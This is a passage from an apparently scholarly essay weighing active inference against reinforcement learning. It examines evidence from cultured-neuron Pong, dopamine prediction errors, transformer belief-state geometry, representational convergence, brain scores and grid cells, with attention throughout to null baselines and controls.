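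The two accounts disagree when the agent can get information it has no use for. Suppose the key door now also hides a note giving the colour of a distant room, which is equally likely to be any of four colours and affects nothing else in the game. In active inference, this information lowers the plan's expected free energy by ln 4, or 1.39. The key door's score falls from 1.61 to 0.22, the same as the coin door's, so the agent should open each door half the time. The reinforcement learner should still open the coin door 80% of the time. In 100 choices, the active inference agent should open the coin door about 50 times and the reinforcement learner about 80 times, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

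A defender of reinforcement learning could add a curiosity bonus, an extra reward for finding something out. A fixed bonus of 1.39 for reading a note would reproduce the 50%. But if the note identified one of sixteen colours, the information would be worth 2.77, and the active inference agent should choose the key and the note 80% of the time, while the learner with the fixed bonus would stay at 50%.

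If the bonus is instead proportional to the information gained, the learner matches active inference in every version of this game, so no record of their choices can distinguish them. They may still differ internally. In active inference, a preference for coins is an expectation of getting coins, so an agent that likes coins should overestimate its chances of finding one. A reinforcement learner need not, because it can keep its rewards separate from its forecasts.

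### Six predictions of active inference

The 2026 review *Prediction in action* looks for such differences in the human brain. It covers action planning, decision-making, movement control, and sensorimotor adaptation, which is how people adjust when their movements start to have different effects. The rival accounts include reinforcement learning and theories based on utility. For movement, they also include optimal feedback control (the brain computes the corrections that reach the goal with the least effort), the equilibrium point hypothesis (the brain sets a posture and the limb settles into it), and theories in which the brain sends commands to the muscles.

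The review lists six predictions as unique to active inference. The second column of the table gives a reply that a defender of a rival account could make.

| Prediction | A rival's reply |
|---|---|
| Goal-directed action relies on over-optimistic beliefs about what will happen | Some reinforcement learners also start with high estimates, so that they try everything |
| When options are equally good, people choose the most informative one | So does a learner with a curiosity bonus |
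| People explore more randomly when their beliefs about which plan to follow are less precise | Many learning models already have a setting for randomness |
| The motor cortex encodes the sensations a movement should produce, and these depend on context | A brain that sends commands may also forecast their effects |
| Before a movement, the brain turns down sensation early and unselectively, and the movement cannot start otherwise | A forecast of the movement's effects should cancel only those effects |
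| The strength of a movement depends on precision | A controller may also act more forcefully when its information is better |

The fifth prediction looks like the best basis for an experiment. In active inference, an arm starts to move because the brain predicts that it is already moving. Sensory signals show that the arm is still, so the brain has to weaken them or they would correct the prediction. On the rival account, the brain predicts the sensations its own movement will cause and cancels only those, which would explain why people can't tickle themselves. Just before people moved, an experimenter could give them a tap on the skin that was unrelated to the movement. Active inference implies that the tap should feel weaker than usual, which the rival account gives no reason to expect.

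*Prediction in action* finds existing work broadly consistent with some of the six, but calls the support "fragmentary" because most of the studies were not designed to distinguish active inference from its competitors. Evidence from such studies accumulates slowly. If active inference gives a result a probability of 0.8 and the rival gives it 0.7, ten independent successes favour active inference by only 3.8 to 1. If the rival instead gave the result a probability of 0.1, a single success would favour active inference by 8 to 1.

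A researcher could use games like the one above to test the predictions about optimism, information and exploration in a language model, but the predictions about movement have no obvious counterpart there.

### Reinforcement learning as a special case

Active inference reduces to reinforcement learning when nothing is hidden from the agent, and its defenders count this in its favour. But it also means that no behaviour in a fully visible world can favour active inference over reinforcement learning, so a test between the two has to hide something from the agent.

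The rival account can also be extended to handle hidden states. Researchers in reinforcement learning have long done this by letting the agent learn from its beliefs about those states, an approach that *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) traces back to 1965. The named rival should therefore be a learner with both beliefs and curiosity, because beating one with neither would prove little.

It is also unclear which mathematical objective active inference refers to. In *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, Kenny derives perception and action from a single criterion, the divergence between the agent's predictions and its model of the world. For perception, this criterion is the same as variational free energy. For action, it differs by an entropy term (a measure of how spread out a distribution is) from a form of expected free energy that other active inference researchers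 have not used. Standard machine learning methods can optimise Kenny's criterion without calculating expected free energy.

The experiment with the useless note would test only the version of active inference that scores plans by expected free energy, so other versions might still be correct if the agent ignored the note. The free energy principle (FEP) cannot be used to decide which version is right because, as Kenny points out, it does not specify a precise objective for action. Kenny also relies on earlier work showing that many reinforcement learning algorithms solve problems of the same mathematical kind. Anyone who claims that active inference beats reinforcement learning should therefore write down both objectives and show that they differ on the task.

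### What the DishBrain experiment showed

Leventov thought the *Pong*-playing neurons in the DishBrain study would be hard to explain without active inference. In that study, *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) started from the theory. They reasoned that if neurons act to avoid surprise, following their mistakes with unpredictable input should be enough to train them.

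The neurons came from mouse embryos or human stem cells and grew on a chip covered with electrodes. Eight electrodes signaled the ball's position by which one was active and how fast it pulsed. Activity in some regions of the culture moved the paddle up, and activity in others moved it down. After a hit, all eight electrodes pulsed together at 100 hertz for a tenth of a second. After a miss, the neurons received random pulses for four seconds, and the ball set off again in a random direction.

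The main experiment compared the first five minutes of each of 399 sessions with the last fifteen. The controls moved the paddle using a chip without cells, cultures that received no information about the game, or computer-generated noise. Both kinds of neurons improved, but none of these controls did. Kidney cells, which are electrically inactive, showed no learning either. The noise control moved the paddle more than the neurons did without playing better, so extra movement does not explain the result.

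The improvement had a *t* value (its size divided by its standard error) of 10.4 for human neurons and 6.2 for mouse neurons. The average improvement was therefore roughly 0.6 to 0.9 times the standard deviation of improvement across sessions. But the 138 human sessions came from only 11 cultures. If sessions from the same culture had a correlation of 0.3, the 138 sessions would provide about as much information as 31 independent ones, and the *t* value would be about 4.9. This would still be good evidence of some improvement. But the human neurons began worse than most of the controls, so part of their gain was catching up, and neither kind of culture became good at *Pong*, with rallies still averaging roughly one hit. The cultures also seemed to start afresh in each session.

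A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied what happened after a miss. Cultures that received random pulses improved. Those that received four seconds of silence before the ball restarted did not improve significantly, though they ended up playing better than cultures whose ball bounced and carried on. Kagan and colleagues interpret this as cultures learning more when the outcome was less predictable, since even after silence the ball restarted in a random direction.

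Their measurements inside the cultures fit this less well. They used the entropy of the neurons' responses as a stand-in for average surprise, and silence raised it even more than random pulses did. If neurons learn to avoid whatever raises this measure, they should have learned at least as much from silence as from random pulses. Kagan and colleagues answer that entropy inside the culture need not mirror entropy in its input, and that minimising entropy may be too simple an account of behaviour. They may be right, but they gave this explanation after seeing the result. They call their findings supportive but "not conclusive".

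### Whether the result needed the free energy principle

The obvious rival is synaptic plasticity. In Hebbian plasticity, neurons that fire together strengthen their connections, and in homeostatic plasticity, neurons adjust to keep their overall activity within bounds. The pulses after a hit could have strengthened the connections that had just moved the paddle correctly, and the pulses after a miss could have disrupted those that had moved it wrongly. Kagan and colleagues describe this possibility themselves and suggest that it may be the mechanism behind the free-energy account. A blog post by The NESS (2022), a skeptics' society, gives a similar explanation, in which predictable stimulation reinforced random firing that happened to go in the right direction. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre found the results unsurprising because networks of neurons learn this way in the brain.

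The experiment can't separate these accounts, because the two kinds of feedback differed in more than predictability. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the pulses after a miss had twice the voltage of those after a hit, lasted forty times as long and came at a twentieth of the frequency.

A better test would follow every miss with four seconds of pulses at the same voltage and rate. One group of cultures would get a new random pattern each time, and the other would get the same recorded pattern after every miss. Active inference predicts that the second group will learn less as the pattern becomes familiar. If the neurons learn from misses simply because strong stimulation disrupts recent connections, both groups should learn equally well.

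Much of the public argument concerned the word "sentience" in the title. Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023), in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, objected to such claims. Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023), in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, replied that they had defined the word and used it in the technical sense it has in work on the FEP. Which side is right about the word does not affect what the neurons learned or why.

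### Later tests on neurons and zebrafish

Separate experiments tested whether cultured neurons can work out the hidden causes of their input, as a guest at a party separates two voices. In *Cultured Cortical Neurons Can Perform Blind Source Separation*, Isomura, Kotani and Jimbo (2015) found that rat neurons learned to respond to one source in a mixture and ignore the other. In *In vitro neural networks minimise variational free energy*, Isomura and Friston (2018) then compared such responses with those of an ideal Bayesian observer.

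*Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks* goes further by making a forecast. Two hidden sources switched on and off at random, and electrodes stimulated cultured neurons according to the sources' states. Sixteen electrodes copied the first source 75% of the time and the second 25% of the time, and another sixteen did the reverse. The researchers used the neurons' responses early in training to estimate a model of the culture, then predicted how its connections would change and how it would respond after learning. They also used drugs to make the cultures more or less excitable. In the model, excitability encodes the prior belief about the sources. The drugs disrupted the inference as a changed prior should.

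These forecasts could have failed, so their success is evidence for the model, but it is equally good evidence for a rival account that does not involve beliefs. The method depends on a proof that, for this class of networks, variational free energy is the same function that the network's activity and plasticity minimise. The resulting learning rule is Hebbian plasticity with a homeostatic correction, and a neuroscientist who began with that rule and the same starting data would predict the same changes. The review *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* calls these results the most direct evidence yet that such cultures perform variational Bayesian inference. But no experiment on these networks could favour the Bayesian account over the plasticity account, because the proof implies that the two equations never give different predictions.

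Khajehnejad and colleagues compared the *Pong* cultures with three deep reinforcement learning algorithms. They gave each algorithm 70 practice episodes because a culture played about 69 rallies in 20 minutes. The cultures did better. This result concerns how quickly these systems learn, and it does not rule out that the neurons were doing some form of reinforcement learning, because another reinforcement learner might need far fewer episodes.

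In 2021 Makio Torigoe and colleagues reported a related experiment on zebrafish, which learned to escape from danger in virtual reality. In about a third of the fish, a group of neurons became active when the scenery differed from the favourable scenery the fish should have expected. These fish escaped more efficiently than the others, which suggested that they acted to reduce a prediction error. But a feedback controller that compares the present view with a target view would need the same signal. The fish with the signal may also have been better learners.

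### Dopamine and the temporal-difference error

Reinforcement learning has itself made discriminating predictions about the brain. The most famous come from temporal-difference learning, an algorithm that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s for programs that learn to predict reward. At every moment, the program calculates an error,

δ = r + V(after) − V(before)

r is the reward just received, V(before) is the reward the program predicted a moment ago, and V(after) is the further reward it predicts now. (The full version also discounts later rewards.) Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times, and a drop of juice worth 1 always follows one second later.

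| Event | Error before learning | Error after learning |
|---|---|---|
| The light comes on | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 |
| The juice arrives | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| The juice fails to arrive on time | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

So the error should move from the juice to the light, and it should be negative at the moment expected juice fails to come. Wolfram Schultz and his group found this pattern in the dopamine neurons of monkeys. The neurons fired in a burst at unexpected juice, and after training they fired at the cue instead. When the juice did not come, their firing dropped below its usual rate at about the time the juice was due. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague published a paper interpreting these signals as temporal-difference errors.

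Some of the recordings were older than the interpretation, so this was only partly an advance prediction. But the algorithm came from computer science, and nobody had adjusted it to fit data from monkeys. It also had clear rivals that did not make the same prediction. If dopamine signalled pleasure, the burst should have kept occurring when the juice arrived. An older model of conditioning, which updates once per trial, includes a prediction error but doesn't predict when within the trial it should occur.

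In 2001 Pascale Waelti, Anthony Dickinson and Schultz tested the idea by teaching monkeys that one picture predicted juice, then showing a second picture alongside it before the juice arrived. Temporal-difference learning predicts that the second picture will not come to excite the dopamine neurons, because the first already predicts the juice and leaves no error to learn from. If pairing with juice were enough, the second picture would excite them too. The neurons mostly responded little to it. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues artificially activated rats' dopamine neurons when an expected reward arrived, and the rats then did learn about a redundant second cue.

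Another experiment tested two explanations for the steady rise in dopamine as a mouse approaches a reward. Dopamine could signal the value of the mouse's position, or it could be an error signal, which would also rise if that value climbs faster and faster near the goal. In 2020, HyungGoo Kim and colleagues separated the two by teleporting mice forward in a virtual corridor. A value signal should jump and stay up after the teleport, but dopamine spiked and fell back, as an error signal should.

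The distributional version of the theory also came from AI, where programs had learned better by predicting the whole range of possible rewards instead of just the average. It assumes that different neurons give different weight to good and bad surprises. Suppose a reward is either 0 or 10 drops with equal probability. A neuron that weighs both kinds of surprise equally comes to expect 5 drops. One that weighs good surprises three times as heavily comes to expect 7.5, and one with the opposite bias comes to expect 2.5. If 6 drops then arrive, the first and third neurons should fire more than usual and the second should fire less. In the older version, every neuron expects 5 drops, so they should all fire more.

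Will Dabney and colleagues checked this in mice in 2020 and found that different neurons switched from firing less to firing more at different reward sizes. The theory also implied that neurons with higher switching points would respond relatively more strongly to good surprises, and they did. This second result matters because random variation between neurons could have produced the different switching points by itself.

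Temporal-difference learning has since faced challenges. The simplest form of the theory predicts that the dopamine burst will move gradually backwards from the reward to the cue during training. Early studies did not find this shift, and theorists could explain its absence by letting one error update several earlier moments at once. Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues did observe the shift in 2022, but by then the theory could accommodate either result. In the same year, Huijeong Jeong and colleagues proposed that dopamine helps animals look back from a reward to its likely causes. In one test, they gave mice rewards at random times and found that the dopamine response grew with experience, whereas a standard prediction error should have stayed the same or shrunk. Luke Coddington and colleagues argued in 2023 that dopamine sets how fast an animal learns instead of serving as the error it learns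 from.

Defenders of temporal-difference learning reply that it fits some of these results once the model includes what animals expect between trials. The dispute is unsettled, but each side can name experiments for which the two accounts predict different results. Active inference theorists instead interpret dopamine as a signal of how precise the brain's beliefs about its plans are. To compete, they need to specify recordings that their interpretation predicts and both other accounts rule out.

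### A fractal inside a transformer

The clearest advance prediction about an artificial network comes from computational mechanics, a theory of what an optimal predictor has to keep track of. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) applied the theory to a small transformer they trained to predict the next letter in sequences from a process called Mess3. Mess3 moves at random among three hidden states and emits an A, B or C at each step. Even an observer who knows all the rules has to keep inferring its current state.

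Suppose, with simpler numbers than the real ones, that the process stays in its state with probability 0.8 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.1. It then emits its new state's own letter with probability 0.7 and each other letter with probability 0.15. An observer who starts out considering the three states equally likely and sees an A should give them probabilities of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15. If a B follows, these become 0.34, 0.55 and 0.12. If the letters came in the order BA instead, the first two numbers would be swapped, so the observer's beliefs should depend on the order of the letters as well as on how many of each appeared.

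Each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners each stand for certainty about one state. Seeing an A squeezes the triangle into a smaller, distorted copy near one corner, and seeing a B or a C does the same near the other corners. Repeating this produces copies within copies, so the beliefs form a fractal. Shai and colleagues could calculate its shape from the rules of Mess3 without looking at a network.

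They predicted that the network would contain the same shape. A transformer's residual stream is the running list of numbers that its layers read from and add to. In their network, it had 64 numbers for each position in the text. They used linear regression to find the flat projection of these numbers that best matched the correct beliefs. When they plotted the projected points, the fractal appeared.

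To test whether a regression with 64 numbers to combine could produce almost any shape, Shai and colleagues assigned the correct beliefs to the wrong sequences. This kept the fractal as the target but broke its connection to the text, and the regression then put every point near the centre of the triangle. In another control, they fitted the regression on 20% of the data, and it still worked on the other 80%. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, so it did not come from the architecture alone.

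A sceptic could still hold that the network represents only the probabilities of the next letter, which is all that training directly rewards. Mess3 doesn't rule this out, because its next-letter probabilities preserve the pattern of the beliefs. Shai and colleagues separated the two accounts with another process, which emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Whatever the first bit is, the second is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But an observer's beliefs after the first bit should depend on what it was, because the third bit will equal the second if the first was 0 and differ from it if the first was 1.

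If the network tracks beliefs, the distances between its internal states should follow the distances between beliefs. If it tracks only the next bit, the distances between its internal states should follow the differences in next-bit probabilities. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the distances between internal states scored 0.95 against beliefs and 0.31 against next-bit probabilities.

For this process, the beliefs appeared only in all the layers taken together, not in the last layer. The theory allows that, because the network can discard distinctions it no longer needs just before it produces its output. But the freedom to choose which layers to examine weakens the prediction. A stricter version would specify the layers before training.

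Later papers have made the theory more specific. An ideal observer updates its belief one letter at a time, while a transformer's attention mechanism combines information from many earlier positions at once. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) works out how attention changes the ideal updates and tests the result on trained networks. *Beliefs in feedback* extends the method to agents that influence each other. It reports that a 2026 study of transformers trained on random walks found that they compute in two stages, first summarising the past and then turning the summary into predictions, and that different versions of the task share the summary.

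The number of dimensions a network uses can also distinguish between accounts. If two agents have three hidden states each, a complete belief about both takes eight independent numbers. Separate beliefs about each agent take only four, but they lose any information about how the two agents' states are connected. Researchers who know the hidden process can calculate both patterns and check which one a network contains. Nobody knows the hidden process behind ordinary language, so nobody can yet calculate the corresponding pattern for a chatbot.

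These results do not favour the FEP over computational mechanics, because the correct Bayesian belief is also the one that minimises variational free energy. A free-energy theorist who used the true rules of Mess3 as the generative model would have predicted the same fractal. The two theories might disagree about a network too small to hold the exact beliefs. Once a theorist specifies which approximate beliefs the network can form, variational free energy implies particular errors, and the theorist could publish that prediction before anyone trains the network. The 2025 work on attention already offers a rival account for that test, because it uses the architecture itself to derive how the network's beliefs depart from the ideal ones.

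## Checking claimed likeness between brains and networks against a baseline

Two people who each like nine films in ten will agree on 82% of films if their tastes are unrelated, because they will both like 81% and both dislike 1%. Agreement on 82% of films is therefore no evidence that they share a taste. The 82% is a null baseline, the score a comparison would give if the claimed relation did not exist.

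Much of the evidence that brains and artificial networks follow one principle is either a score of this kind or a pattern in a network that looks like one in a brain. Shai and colleagues had calculated their fractal before they looked for it, and they knew what their regression produced when they paired beliefs with the wrong texts. When a claim of likeness lacks these safeguards, readers have to work out what the score would have been without the claimed likeness.

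### Why large networks look alike

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed by Huh and colleagues, claims that networks converge as they become more capable. Researchers usually test it with about a thousand captioned pictures. A vision model receives the pictures, a language model receives the captions, and each turns every item into a list of numbers, called its representation. The two models' lists have different lengths and their numbers don't correspond, so researchers compare the relations among the items within each model. If the vision model places a picture of a lighthouse close to one of a harbour, the language model should place their captions close together too.

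Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the whole pattern of similarities among the items and equals 1 when the two patterns match. Mutual nearest neighbours is a local measure that counts how many of the ten items closest to each item in one network are also among the ten closest to it in the other.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, by Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić, shows that CKA can rise with the size of the networks whether or not they converge. This is partly because of width, the number of values in each list. In a space with many dimensions, random points all lie at roughly the same distance from one another. Two wide networks full of noise therefore have nearly the same pattern of distances, which raises their CKA score. For pure noise the score is about d/(n + d), where d is the width and n the number of items. With 1,024 items, two noise networks of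 width 256 would score 0.2, and two of width 4,096 would score 0.8. The effect is weaker in practice because real activity is less spread out than noise. But more capable models tend to be wider, so the effect pushes scores in the direction the hypothesis predicts.

The mutual nearest neighbours measure hardly has this problem. Two random sets of ten neighbours, each drawn from the same 1,023, share about 1% of their members on average, however wide the networks are.

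Depth also inflates the scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Suppose chance scores average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.02. Two 12-layer networks offer 144 pairs of layers, and the best of 144 independent chance scores would average about 0.15. A 48-layer and a 24-layer network offer 1,152 pairs, and the best would average about 0.17. (Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real inflation is smaller.)

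Gröger and colleagues measure the baseline with a permutation test. They shuffle the captions, so that the lighthouse may be paired with a caption about a tax form, and repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. They do this a few hundred times and set the threshold at the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed. A real score below the threshold counts as 0, and they rescale the rest so that a perfect match still counts as 1. With a threshold of 0.30, a raw score of 0.40 becomes (0.40 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30), or 0.14.

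They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. CKA's correlation with the language models' capability ranking fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85, but the distances to those neighbours did not match across networks. Videos gave the same pattern.

So more capable networks are increasingly similar in which items they place close together, but the evidence that they converge on one overall geometry mostly disappears. With a correlation of 0.45, a weak trend may remain. Gröger and colleagues call the narrower claim "Aristotelian". They describe their result as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, because networks with the same full geometry would also have the same neighbours.

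### Which items are related, and how far apart they are

Unlike the measures that failed, the one that survived is local and ignores distances. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, separated these two properties by adding a global measure that also ignores distances. They connected all the items in each network by the set of links with the smallest total length, then counted how many links the two networks had in common. After the same correction, this overlap was significant for all 204 pairs and generally rose with the models' size.

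They then gave less credit for a shared link or neighbour when the networks disagreed about its length. With a setting that removes about 60% of the credit for a 10% disagreement, the local score fell to 39% of its former value and the global score to 35%. Some fall was inevitable because the new rule can only lower scores. More importantly, larger models also lost much of their advantage over smaller ones as the rule became stricter. You et al. conclude that networks converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart those items are.

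However, their global measure partly reflects local structure. The shortest set of links always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the total. Two networks with the same nearest neighbours will therefore share much of the set. This may partly explain why the local and global scores had a rank correlation of 0.97 across the 204 pairs. A stronger test would count only the links that join distant clusters.

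### What networks share before training

Shuffling the captions shows whether two networks are related at all, but it cannot show that they learned the relation. The natural baseline for testing that is a pair of untrained networks with the same designs as the trained ones but random weights.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) made this comparison with 14 language models and 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. Pairs of untrained models had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for pairs of trained models. Width cannot explain the difference, because each model is equally wide before and after training. Untrained models also scored higher on nearest neighbours, with 0.592 compared with 0.435 for trained ones. Chance would give less than 0.01, so the similarity between untrained models was not due to chance, even though they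 had learned nothing. A random network still tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, and all these networks received the same problems.

Usama and Chang overstate their evidence when they infer that training drives models apart from a common starting point. In the middle layers, their trained models reached a CKA of 0.944, higher than the average for untrained ones. They also report that trained models agree well (0.875) in the layers before a probe can predict whether the answer will be right and poorly (0.274) in the layers after that, a difference hidden by an average over all layers. Training may make models more alike while they process the problem and less alike while they prepare the answer.

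CKA was higher on problems that few models solved (0.897) than on those that most solved (0.830). If networks converged because they represented reality accurately, they should instead agree most on the problems they solve. Mathematics was an exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. The five problems that every model solved scored 0.912, but that figure is nearly meaningless because, with so few items, wide networks get a high CKA almost regardless of what is compared.

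### How researchers calculate a brain score

A brain score measures how well a network's internal activity predicts recorded brain activity. In a typical study, people read sentences in a scanner that measures blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels. Researchers give the same sentences to a language model and record the activity of one of its layers. They fit a regression on most of the sentences to predict each voxel's signal from a weighted sum of the model's activity, then test it on the rest. The score is the correlation between predicted and real brain activity, or the share of variance explained. Researchers often report the best layer's score.

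Many studies also divide the result by a noise ceiling, an estimate of the best score possible with such noisy recordings. This is reasonable, but it makes a weak relation look strong. With a ceiling of 0.32, a correlation of 0.21 becomes a brain score of 0.65, although the regression explains only about 4% of the variance in the recordings.

In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues calculated brain scores for 43 models. On one dataset, the language model GPT2-XL accounted for all the variance that the noise ceiling allowed. Schrimpf's team took this as evidence that the brain, like GPT2-XL, may be optimising for predicting the next word. Untrained models also scored surprisingly well, which suggested to some researchers that the transformer design is itself brain-like.

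### Sentence length, position and the order of the scans

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed the three datasets from that study. In the main one, people read passages of three or four sentences, and the scanner took one image after each sentence. Brain activity in such recordings changes slowly, so images from the same passage resemble each other whatever the sentences mean. Earlier studies had assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so a regression could do well on a test sentence by using cues to which passage it came from.

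To see how much this mattered, Feghhi and colleagues built a predictor that contains no language at all. It encodes only which passage a brain image belongs to and which images in that passage are close in time. It predicted better than GPT2-XL, and it accounted for 82% of what GPT2-XL explained in the first of the dataset's two experiments and 63% in the second. When they instead kept whole passages out of the training set, the ranking of the layers nearly reversed, and the middle layers did best instead of worst.

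Under this stricter split, untrained GPT2-XL's score came almost entirely from the length of each sentence and its position in the passage, which together accounted for 98% of the score in one experiment and 100% in the other. A network with random weights can encode both. Its first layer tends to give every word a slightly positive average value, so the sum over a sentence grows with the number of words. The network also adds a marker to each word for its position in the text, and even random markers differ from one position to the next.

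Trained GPT2-XL did contain more. The researchers added simpler features one by one, and the table shows how much of the model's score those features could explain at each step.

| Features | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39% | 61% |
| + meanings of single words, without context | 81% | 90% |
| + which sense of a word the sentence uses | 86% | 93% |
| + grammatical structure | 90% | 98% |

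GPT2-XL explained only 3 to 4% of the variance to begin with. On a second dataset, recorded with electrodes, the position of a word in its sentence accounted for 82% of GPT2-XL's score. On the third, GPT2-XL did no better than guessing the same value every time.

These results undermine the 2021 argument about next-word prediction, but they don't rule out some likeness. A brain and a language model that both represent the meanings of single words share a nontrivial feature. The share due to sentence length may also depend on the method. Feghhi and colleagues added up the activity for all the words in a sentence, which makes length easy to infer, whereas earlier studies of this dataset used only the last word. They also warn that the gap between simple features and a full language model might be larger in recordings with far more data per person.

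### Later evidence for and against brain scores

In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 studies published since 2023, 22 of which used this regression method. They judged the evidence favourable to the idea that brains are part of the convergence Huh and colleagues proposed. Several studies found that larger models predict brain activity better. In one of the reviewed studies, Merlin and Toneva found that some of the match between models and the brain's language regions remains after controlling for single words and for the models' skill at predicting the next word.

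The same review also describes a study by Lin and colleagues that compared trained models with untrained ones of the same design and width. Once they controlled for width, larger models no longer matched the brain better. Another study found that a model trained on 100 million words comes close to the maximum score, and that getting better at prediction after that does not raise it. We would not expect either result if models approached the brain's representation as they improved. López-Cardona and colleagues nevertheless count the findings as support for the hypothesis that larger and more capable models match the brain better. A simple tally of studies would also favor that hypothesis, because most of the studies counted did not include the control that changed the result in Lin's.

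Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, tested whether any transformer could predict brain activity. Three models trained to fill in gaps in protein sequences had brain scores of 0.03 or less, while the weakest model trained on text had 0.23. So being a large trained network is not enough to predict brain activity. But the control is lenient, because a protein model's vocabulary consists of amino acids and an English sentence may give it almost no usable input. Parra did not test untrained language models or sentence length, and does not say whether the test sentences came from the same passages as the training sentences.

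Parra also found that scores fell by as much as 0.4 when he removed the models' information about word order, and he interpreted this as a sign that the match depends on structure. That may be so, but the models had never worked without this information and would probably have processed the sentences badly in other ways too. Position markers can also reveal sentence length, so the rival explanation that Parra did not test could account for the drop.

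An experiment that changes the network can show more than one that only measures it. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, further trained three small language models to keep predicting words while making their activity useless for predicting the brain recordings of a person reading the same text. Control models had the same training, but with the brain images in shuffled order. On more than 200 tests of syntax, meaning, reasoning and other aspects of language, the models that had lost their match with the brain did worse than the controls. Models trained to match the brain more closely did better than the controls, though they did not always beat the original models.

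The effect was less clear for GPT-2. It narrowly missed significance on one set of recordings and was inconsistent on the other, where the training had removed less of the match. The comparison included only participants for whom the match fell significantly but word prediction did not.

The information that predicts brain activity in these models is therefore also useful for language, which would be surprising if brain scores reflected only scanner artefacts. It is still unclear what this information is. It may be mostly the meanings of single words, as Feghhi's results suggest. If so, removing it would hurt a model on language tests whether or not brains had anything to do with it. The controls cannot exclude this, because shuffled brain images contain no information about the text, so using them removes nothing in particular from the model. A better control would remove an equal amount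 of information about word meanings, with the target taken from a dictionary instead of a brain. If the models without brain alignment did worse than these controls too, the case for a deeper likeness would be much stronger.

### Grid cells and the settings that produce them

Sometimes the evidence is a picture instead of a score. Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a region that helps animals find their way. Each fires at many places in a room, and these places form a regular hexagonal pattern, like the centres of the cells in a honeycomb. The animal uses grid cells for path integration, which means tracking its position from its own movements.

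If a network trained on path integration developed hexagonal grid cells by itself, this would suggest that brains and networks find the same solution because they face the same problem. *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026), a review of twenty years of theory, attributes the first such reports to two groups. Cueva and Wei found grid-like units, though many of the grids were square. Banino and colleagues found units that were somewhat grid-like, but other researchers worried that a null baseline of smoothed random noise would look just as grid-like. Sorscher and colleagues then obtained clear hexagons and explained mathematically where they came from.

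Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No free lunch from deep learning in neuroscience*, trained networks with a wide range of settings. According to their poster summary, the networks almost always learned to path-integrate but almost never developed grid-like units. The few that did needed a particular kind of training target with carefully chosen settings. Medical Xpress (2022) also reported that very few networks produced grid-like activity without added constraints.

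The training target explains much of the likeness. Networks in these studies often learn to predict the activity of place cells, neurons that fire at one spot in a room. If each place cell's activity is a simple bump around its spot, the target has no characteristic spacing, and hexagons do not appear. Sorscher and colleagues instead used a narrow bump minus a wider one, which makes the target strongest at one wavelength. With bumps 10 and 20 centimetres wide, that wavelength is about 65 centimetres, and doubling both widths would double it. The network then represents waves of this length, and because its units' firing rates cannot go below zero, the waves combine into hexagons. The researcher's choice of widths therefore sets the grid's spacing before training starts.

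One reply to the charge of tuning is that the brain could use the same settings. Dorrell and Whittington accept this, and call the need for tuning interesting but "clearly not fatal". They are right that a process can be real even if few settings produce it. But on this reply, the network is evidence only that path integration can produce hexagons when combined with this target, not that it does so by itself. The reply also assumes that the brain uses this target, which could be false.

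So far the evidence does not favor that claim. A simple bump fits real place cells better than the difference of two bumps does, and many of the more realistic training targets do not produce grids. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) concludes that grid cells in brains probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

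The number of attempts also matters. Suppose one setting in fifty produces hexagons for reasons unrelated to brains. A team that tries 100 settings has an 87% chance of finding at least one that does. If it publishes only that network, readers will see a striking match but can't tell that the search was likely to produce one anyway.

By 2026 the field had nevertheless made progress, mostly by testing whether networks matched more than the hexagons. Real grid cells come in groups called modules. Cells in one module have grids with the same spacing and orientation, but shifted relative to each other, and an animal has several modules with different spacings. Networks that encode position efficiently but do not path-integrate can develop hexagonal grids, but these fall into two sets rotated 30 degrees from each other. Adding path integration aligns them. Several modules emerge only if the training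 objective also stops rewarding the network for separating places it can already tell apart. Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models in which several aligned modules emerge as the best solution, one from their own group and one from Schaeffer's.

They conclude that grid cells are a precise code for position that supports path integration under biological limits such as low firing rates, and that networks with all these ingredients learn grid cells robustly. This is compatible with the 2022 sweep's criticism that path integration alone is not enough. But they have a stake in the answer and admit that nobody yet knows exactly which constraints are necessary.

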